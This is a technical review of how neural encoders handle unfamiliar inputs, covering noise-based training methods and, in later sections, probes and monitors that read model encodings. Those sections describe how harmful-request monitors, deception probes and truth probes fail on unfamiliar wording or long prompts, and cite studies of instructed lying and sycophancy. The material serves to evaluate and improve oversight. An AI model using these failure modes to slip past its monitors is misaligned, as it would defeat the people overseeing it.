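Hein and colleagues proposed a version that uses noise images as the outliers, along with the nearby variant of each that the classifier labels most confidently. This greatly reduced confidence on such inputs with little loss of accuracy, but noise images and their variants don't resemble other unfamiliar inputs, such as an image of a dog given to a cat classifier.

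Outliers closer to the training data would help more with unfamiliar inputs that resemble that data. But some of these outliers may belong to the training classes, like many images in the test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected. Training a classifier to be unsure about such images would lower its confidence in correct answers.

The outlier loss also constrains only the output. If the last layer has no biases, an encoding of all zeros gives every class the same score, so the encoder can satisfy the loss by encoding every outlier as all zeros. This feature collapse doesn't harm the classifier, but it would make the encodings useless for an image search that had to tell the outliers apart.

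Some methods leave the encoder unchanged and estimate uncertainty separately. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, train a separate uncertainty model for an existing network, using a noise-based curriculum. They report consistently better results than leading alternatives across diverse benchmarks. Such a model may give better warnings about bad encodings, but it doesn't improve the encodings themselves.

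### Warming up on noise before the real data

A network can also be trained to give low-confidence outputs before it learns its task. Cheon and Paik (2026), in *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, argue that overconfidence begins with the random starting weights. Their preprint, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), shows that untrained networks already favour some classes with high confidence.

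The remedy is a short warm-up before ordinary training. The network trains on images of Gaussian noise with random class labels, with new images and labels at every step. Because the labels are unrelated to the images, the network does best by giving its default output.

The preprint tests this on fully connected networks with two to six layers, trained on between 500 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The warm-up reduced calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, at every combination of depth and training set size, most clearly in deep networks with little data. After training on 4,000 photographs, a six-layer network with a warm-up was also more accurate than one without. Networks with a warm-up were less confident on photographs of house numbers, and their confidence better separated these from CIFAR-10 photographs (p < 0.001 across ten networks).

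Nothing in the later training preserves the caution, but it may last because that training doesn't undo all of the warm-up's changes to the first layer. Under plain gradient descent, 1,000 photographs can change the layer's weights in at most 1,000 of the 3,072 input directions, so the warm-up's changes in the other directions remain. This would explain why the effect is strongest with little data. It can't be the whole explanation, since the experiments used the Adam optimizer and weight decay, which also change the weights in other directions.

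KAIST expects the method to apply to nearly all deep learning models, according to its announcement, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026). But Cheon and Paik acknowledge that the evidence in the preprint comes from small networks and simple tasks. The warm-up also trains the network to give cautious outputs, much as Kang and colleagues did with their abstaining model through the choice of loss. A network can give such outputs by ignoring the noise, so the warm-up doesn't require it to encode noise images informatively.

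### Preserving distances

Some developers rule out feature collapse by constraining the encoder with a two-sided Lipschitz condition, which requires the distance between two encodings to be at least K_L and at most K_U times the distance between the inputs. Spectral normalisation provides the upper bound. It finds the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, and scales the matrix down if that value exceeds a limit c. The upper bound alone doesn't prevent collapse, since a matrix of zeros also satisfies it.

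The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that h(x) = x + g(x). If g consists of one normalized matrix and a ReLU operation, which never increases distances, it can change the difference between two inputs by at most c times its length. For c below 1, this gives

(1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x − x′‖

The factors multiply from layer to layer. With c = 0.1, ten layers keep every distance between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original value. With c = 0.5, the bounds are too loose to be of much use, since distances can end up anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times their original value.

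The lower bound also fails when the encoding has fewer numbers than the input, because by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem any continuous map from 784 numbers to fewer gives some pair of different images the same encoding. An autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck therefore can't satisfy the condition for all images, although it might for a lower-dimensional surface of them, such as the digits.

Where the condition does hold, it limits invariance, the ability to ignore differences that don't matter. Suppose two 7s with different slants are 9 apart in pixel space, and one of them is 6 away from a 1. The encodings of the two 7s must be at least 9 · K_L apart, and those of that 7 and the 1 at most 6 · K_U apart. To place that 7 five times as far from the 1 as from the other 7, the encoder needs K_U/K_L to be at least 7.5. Ten layers with c = 0.1 allow a ratio of at most (1.1/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4.

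Detection needs a small K_U/K_L. Suppose every new digit is within 5 of some training digit, and every noise image is at least 15 from all of them. A new digit's encoding is then within 5 · K_U of a training encoding, and a noise image's encoding is at least 15 · K_L from all of them. A distance threshold is guaranteed to separate the two only if 5 · K_U is less than 15 · K_L, so K_U/K_L must be below 3. Bounds this tight rule out the invariance in the example.

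Enforcing the condition reduced collapse in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, so a loose version can still be useful. A developer could also replace pixel distance with a distance that treats slanted 7s as close. But choosing that distance means deciding beforehand which differences matter, which is much of what the encoder was supposed to learn.

### Why structured randomness teaches features

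Noise images can also serve as the main training data. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad, Wulff and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on random crops of artificial images to give similar encodings to crops of the same image and different encodings to crops of different images. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its encodings of ImageNet photographs.

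| Pretraining images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Random overlapping shapes | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Noise with some statistics of photographs | 35.3% |
| Output of an untrained image generator | 38.1% |
| Mixture of four artificial sets | 40.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

The fourth row uses noise that imitates natural photographs but was made without using any. Its coarse variations are stronger than its fine ones, it has patches of colour, and its sharp changes are rare but strong.

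Independent pixels lack such regularities. For uniform noise, the best guess for a missing pixel is 0.5, whatever its neighbours are. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, a linear prediction from just one neighbour removes 0.9² = 81% of the variance, so a network can reduce its error by learning how neighbours relate. Crop matching also requires related pixels, because two crops of a white-noise image that don't overlap have nothing in common for a feature to match. Baradad and colleagues found that accuracy was best when crops differed by an intermediate amount.

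Variety mattered as well as realism. Across the artificial sets, accuracy was higher when a set covered more of the range of real photographs (correlation 0.83). Accuracy was lower when more of a set's images looked like real ones (−0.67), because the realistic sets tended to cover less of that range.

In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a score from 0 to 0.5. They use a density model of real photographs to rank those photographs from most to least probable and find where each artificial image falls in the ranking. Real photographs are spread evenly over the ranking, and the score measures how far a set of artificial images departs from that even spread. The researchers then pretrain the same transformer on nine image sets.

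| Pretraining images | Mismatch score | Accuracy, frozen encoder | Accuracy after further training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.500 | 20.3% | 52.3% | 15.5% |
| Fractals | 0.426 | 23.9% | 56.7% | 18.7% |
| Output of a trained generator (StyleGAN3) | 0.309 | 24.7% | 57.5% | 18.3% |
| Output of a diffusion model | 0.088 | 29.2% | 59.6% | 21.4% |

Gaussian noise has the worst possible score, meaning the density model rated practically every noise image as less probable than the real photographs. Across the nine sets, lower scores went with higher accuracy (rank correlation −0.87). The study doesn't report results for an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 20.3% came from training on noise.

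Better pretraining images made the encoders more accurate on both clean photographs and the corrupted ones in ImageNet-C, but did not make them more robust to corruption. If the clean and corrupted accuracies both come from frozen encoders, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 77% of clean accuracy for the encoder pretrained on Gaussian noise and 73% for the one pretrained on diffusion images.

The score also did not fully predict accuracy in a second test, on the older sets from Baradad and colleagues. The set with the best match (a score of 0.049) gave 38.8% accuracy, while a set of textured squares with a score of 0.261 gave 41.0%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure what the images show.

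The useful structure doesn't have to be visual. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) first trained an image transformer to fill in missing symbols in strings, then trained it on photographs as usual. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Strings used in the warm-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.5% |
| Correctly nested brackets | 72.0% |
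| Brackets that may cross | 70.1% |
| The nested brackets in shuffled order | 67.2% |
| A random string followed by its copy | 66.4% |

The shuffled strings contain the same symbols as the nested ones, so the benefit came from the order of the symbols. On ImageNet, a bracket warm-up that took 1% of the training budget raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. The warm-up also let the model match ordinary training with 28% fewer photographs. Shinnick and colleagues list behaviour on out-of-distribution data as a question for later work.

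### A guarantee for a whole class of sources

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses random computation to create structure in text. If each character is drawn uniformly from 256 possibilities, no model can do better than guessing uniformly, which takes 8 bits per character. Bloem passes such strings through a recurrent network with random weights, and often through further random networks. The output is still meaningless, but some characters and patterns recur, so a model can learn to predict them from the preceding text.

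The theory offers an unusually broad guarantee. Let p(c) be the probability of drawing the random generator c, and p_c(x) the probability that c produces the text x. The mixture of all generators is

m(x) = Σ p(c) · p_c(x)

Since every term is at least zero, m(x) is at least p(c) · p_c(x) for each c. A model that predicts exactly according to m therefore uses at most −log₂ p(c) more bits to encode a text of any length than the text's true generator, c, would. If p(c) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is at most 100 extra bits, or 0.1 bits per character over 1,000 characters.

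The guarantee holds only for generators in the class, and a trained model only approximates m. After about 20 million random strings, Bloem's transformers predicted Wikipedia text and program code much better than chance, without having trained on either. They also beat a simple model that counted short character sequences in the same context, but not on most of the artificial test sets. They failed a task in which six random bits are followed by the same bits reversed. When Bloem continued training on real text or code, the pretrained model converged about a million examples sooner than one trained from scratch, and both reached similar final performance.

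Pretraining on noise with independent pixels may still suit networks that don't encode new images. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Noise Pretraining for Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) studies networks that each store a single image or video, and includes uniform and Gaussian noise among its pretraining signals. Such a network must be able to fit fine detail but, unlike an encoder, doesn't need features that carry over from one image to the next.

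### What a correct encoding of noise would be

Each of these methods depends on a designer's choice of noise strength, outlier set, distance measure or generator class, so none is general. Combining methods covers more inputs but requires more such choices. The impossibility theorems for detection show that, without further assumptions, familiar data can't determine which inputs to prepare for. Bloem's class of generators is the broadest, but the model trained on it still failed on reversed bits.

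A designer can check how an encoder handles a structured shift, but static has no correct encoding to check against, and the methods conflict on how to encode it. For example, two copies of the same 7, each with its own Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, are about 0.3 × √(2 × 784) = 11.9 apart, slightly farther than two independent images of uniform noise. Noise augmentation trains the encoder to treat the copies alike, while a distance-preserving encoder must keep them at least 11.9 · K_L apart. Treating them alike is correct if the goal is to read the digit, but not if it is to reproduce the image.

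Outlier training can leave the encodings of two noise images identical or far apart. In both cases, a ten-class classifier can output 10% for every class, as long as any difference between the encodings is in directions that the last layer ignores.

Random text comes closer to having a correct encoding. If the tokens are independent and uniform, the correct prediction for the next one is the uniform distribution, so an encoder could give all random strings the same encoding without making predictions worse. But if the string starts to repeat, the correct prediction is the next token of the first copy, which the shared encoding doesn't contain. Whether the encoder should keep the tokens therefore depends on what comes later in the text.

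## Probes, monitors and other tools that read encodings

Tools built on a network's encodings return an answer for every input, however badly the encoder handled it. The most common such tool, a linear probe, turns an encoding z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · z + b)))

The weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples. Suppose a probe screens for harmful requests and has b = −3. In its training data, w · z is about 6 for harmful requests and about 0 for harmless ones, so the probe gives them about a 95% and a 5% probability of being harmful. If the encoding of an unfamiliar harmful request lacks whatever distinguished harmful requests in training, w · z is about 0 and the probe returns 5%, just as it would for a harmless request.

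The 5% is the probe's equivalent of a network's default output. A monitor is a classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs while people use it. This failure is hard to notice in a monitor because it reduces the number of alarms, which also happens when nobody sends harmful requests.

A probe can fail on unfamiliar inputs because the encoding has lost the property or because it contains the property along a direction other than the probe's. Training a new probe on the unfamiliar inputs distinguishes the two cases. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained to recognize correct answers on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on another, HaluEval, which is worse than chance. New probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99 along directions almost perpendicular to the old ones, so the encodings still contained the information.

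### Truthfulness under unfamiliar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the encodings themselves by training new probes on each altered version of a text. The probes separated true statements from false ones in ten language models. The alterations were increasing levels of typos and stray punctuation, unusual word order, translation into French and Spanish, and negation, which reverses whether a statement is true. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by perplexity (e raised to the average surprisal). For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that text.

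For Llama 3.1 8B, three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on short, unaltered true-or-false statements. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarize the fall as a standardized slope, where 0 means no loss, and report −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a small neural network and −0.64 for P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is true and measures the probability of its answer. P(True) uses no trained probe, so the fall is not an artefact of probing.

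The slopes are best for comparing conditions within one analysis. For the small neural network on MMLU, a set of exam questions, the paper gives a slope of −1.76 in one place and −0.53 in another, with the same model. A slope standardized on both axes can't go below −1, so the −1.76 must be on a different scale.

Larger models were not reliably better. With the neural network probe, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest fall (−1.53) and Gemma-3 4B the flattest (−0.07). With P(True), larger Llama models did slightly better than smaller ones. AUROC started higher on questions the model answered correctly, but fell about as fast as on the others. Performance dropped little on sociology and marketing questions but sharply on world history questions, and the topics with the most familiar wording were not the most robust.

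Translation lowered the AUROC a lot but barely changed perplexity, so a text can be unsurprising to a model and still be badly encoded. Negation is known to make probes fail, but it hardly affected the retrained neural network probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. An AUROC of 0 means that every true statement ranks below every false one, so reversing the probe's scores would rank them perfectly. In the middle layers, the probes worked on negated statements without reversal.

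A falling score can also mean that the altered input contains less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each probe score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the whole input:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. A good estimate weights each study by its precision, which depends partly on a hidden quantity, how much the studies really differ. When Garg tested the models on studies with noisier measurements, the R² of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered 82% of the range between floor and ceiling, compared with 78% before. The encodings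 were about as good as before, but the noisier data contained less information about the total weight.

Haller and colleagues' alterations are meant to preserve meaning, but heavy typos can garble the name a statement is about. Without an estimate of the best possible performance on the altered text, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from garbled names.

### Deception probes and writing style

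Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, instructed four sizes of Gemma 3 to respond to factual questions either honestly or with deliberately wrong answers. A linear probe learned to distinguish the two kinds of answer using the encoding of the last token. Kumar then tested the same probe, without retraining it, on answers in eight other writing styles.

| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, familiar style | Mean AUROC, eight other styles |
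|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Every probe was almost perfect on the familiar style, but the largest model's probe was no better than chance on the other styles. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes the superficial cues that the probe had learned.

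Kumar next added four of the eight styles to the training data and tested on the remaining four. The mean AUROC on these was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data, not model size, caused the failure.

The added styles account for only part of this recovery. On the same four styles, the 27-billion-parameter model's original probe scored 0.485. In the second experiment, a probe trained without the added styles scored 0.921, and adding them raised the score to 0.983. Kumar attributes the first increase to moving the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. Probes at both layers were almost perfect on the familiar style, so testing on that style did not reveal that the layer-27 probe would fail on the others.

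These probes may be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the correct answer despite its instructions, yet the probes scored these examples as highly as the successful lies. Kumar notes that this could still be useful for monitoring intent, but the results may not carry over to models that deceive without being told to.

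### Probes that do transfer

Several studies from 2026 found more robust probes, and the studies' designs explain much of the difference. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) argue that earlier tests changed too many things at once. They took 500 medical exam questions and had a language model rewrite each, with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's shorthand and casual internet writing. They then trained probes on the textbook versions to recognize correct answers in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' average AUROC on new textbook questions was 0.775.

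| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Source of the questions (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Source of the questions (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

The shorthand and casual versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, so the modest loss from style is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Haller and colleagues. But an AUROC of 0.775 is only 0.275 above chance, so the change of style removed about a third of the probe's advantage over guessing, and the move to MedMCQA removed about three quarters. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the original exam did not help (0.559 against 0.561). Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop on MedMCQA comes from how its wrong answers were written, though they did not test this directly.

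A probe can also rank inputs in a new style as well as before and still misclassify them. If the style adds the same vector v to every encoding z, every score w · z + b changes by w · v. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but all the scores may now lie on one side of the threshold. For one of the models, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles, so a threshold chosen on textbook questions could be nearly useless for another style.

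Broader training data is the most common remedy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, where the model had changed its answer to match the user's stated belief. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic answers, worked well on all of them, so there was a shared direction that training on one kind of statement had not found.

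Ying and colleagues could account for almost all the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) with a weighted similarity between two probes' directions:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test encodings. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect on that data, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will also do well, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. Computing the correlation requires probe B, and therefore labelled examples of the new kind of statement, so it can explain transfer after the fact but can't predict it for a kind of statement nobody has labelled.

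Joint training does not help every model. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B by 42 and 33 points on two test sets, but by at most about 5 points for the older GPT-2 models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) transferred correctness probes between three datasets. For a Llama model, the probes beat always guessing the more common answer by 18.9 points of accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 points on the others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes were on average less accurate than that guess.

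A probe can fail because of how it combines scores across tokens, even when the encodings and the probe's direction are both fine. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, because the harmless tokens dominate the average. The design they selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest. Although it was also trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of harmful requests in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

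Taking a maximum gives longer prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long harmful requests but flagged 82% of the ordinary ones. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

Two other designs had partial success. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each encoding by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, much as Kolling and colleagues did for images. This raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 for probes moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, but made no real difference for probes that detect unsafe content. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a fixed probe for errors in matching entities to their obligations did better than the model's own confidence on all six models tested when the inputs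 had new vocabulary, new filler text or more interference, and on five of the six when two of these changes were combined.

### Artificial images and artificial encodings

Some methods for explaining networks create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Feature visualization usually starts from a noise image and repeatedly changes its pixels to increase the output of one unit, much like the search by Hein and colleagues. The resulting image is supposed to show what the unit detects.

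Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked whether a network processes these pictures as it does photographs. They used the class units of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, because each unit's meaning is known. If the picture made for the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, its encodings should resemble those of cat photographs in the earlier layers too. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The similarity between the pictures and photographs of the same class was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third, so the pictures activate the class units largely through different processing.

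A small classifier could distinguish the artificial pictures produced by feature visualization from photographs 99.5% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues used it to build networks whose visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, while their accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. These networks are contrived, but they prove that a visualization need not reflect how a unit responds to photographs.

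Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general limit on visualizations, which at best reveal the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest values. For neural networks in general, these extremes do not determine even whether the unit's response to a new image is closer to its maximum or its minimum. For example, two units with a single input between 0 and 1 might compute x and x²⁰. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical, but at x = 0.9 the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.12. The researchers recommend using visualizations to generate ideas about a network and other methods to confirm them.

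Model stitching creates unfamiliar vectors inside the network. It joins the first part of one network, f₁, to the last part of another, g₂, through a small trainable layer T. If the combined network classifies images well, researchers often conclude that the two networks' encodings are interchangeable. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared two ways of training T:

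- Task loss matching minimizes the classification error of g₂(T(f₁(x))).
- Direct matching minimizes ‖T(f₁(x)) − g₁(x)‖, the distance to the encoding that g₂ normally receives.

They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and first stitched each network to itself. Each layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. Direct matching passed this test every time. Task loss matching passed it for 64% of the ResNet layers and 24% of the transformer layers, even though its training started from the direct solution.

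To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained an energy-based detector for each layer. In most cases the detector separated the vectors produced by task loss matching from the layer's normal encodings almost perfectly, although the stitched networks were usually very accurate. For a layer with 512 channels, T has 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 adjustable numbers, and training can use that freedom to produce vectors that g₂ classifies correctly but never receives in normal operation. High accuracy after task loss matching is therefore weak evidence that two encodings are alike, though low accuracy is still good evidence that they are not, since even a layer trained for the task could not connect them.

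### Checks that help

The most useful check is to test a tool on whole data sources that it never trained on. Results on familiar data can't replace this, as the two layers in Kumar's experiment show. The test sources also have to resemble the expected use, because general unfamiliarity poorly predicts failure. By surface measures, patients' forum questions were further from the training questions of Mishra and colleagues than either of the other exam sets was. The probes still scored 0.70 and 0.68 on the forum questions for the two larger models, against 0.52 to 0.60 on MedMCQA across all four models.

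If a tool fails such a test, retraining its probe on a few hundred labelled examples may recover the property. If the retrained probe also scores low, the cause could just be too few examples.

Baselines show how much of a probe's score depends on the network. Garg predicted the coordinates of places around the world from the letter sequences in their names alone, with an R² of 0.61. For places in New York City, this baseline scored 0.33 and published probes on two Llama-2 models scored 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes are no evidence that the models encode a map of the city. Truth probes beat their baseline by much more. A text-only classifier trained on number comparisons was at chance (0.49) on statements about Spanish–English translation, while published probes trained on the same comparisons reached 0.97. This is among the best evidence that a probe can detect something more general than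 wording.

Another baseline is the score of a probe on an untrained copy of the model. Only the trained model's margin over that score is due to training. Shuffling the labels checks the probing procedure. The probes that Mishra and colleagues trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.488, close to chance.

Developers can also run a tool on random tokens or random pixels and record its answers. Random tokens are neither true nor false, so a truth probe that calls most of them true has a default answer of "true", and its "true" verdicts on unfamiliar text deserve less trust. A monitor's designer can then set the threshold so that the default output triggers a review. This catches only failures in which the input stops affecting the output. In other failures, such as those on the noisy faces that Kang and colleagues tested, the input pushes the output away from the default.

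Disagreement between models is another warning sign, as it was for the photographs in the study by Kolling and colleagues. Finding it requires comparing the models on each input, because two probes that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on 20% of inputs. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that small numerical differences between runs changed two to nine times as many verdicts as the change in overall accuracy suggested. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

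A low-compute probe can also pass its uncertain cases to a stronger model. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of requests to a Gemini model and got a lower error rate than the probe or the Gemini model had alone, though the margins of error were wide. This arrangement would miss the harmful request at the start of this section, because the probe confidently scored it at 5%. Catching such errors also requires sending a random sample of the confident verdicts for a second check.
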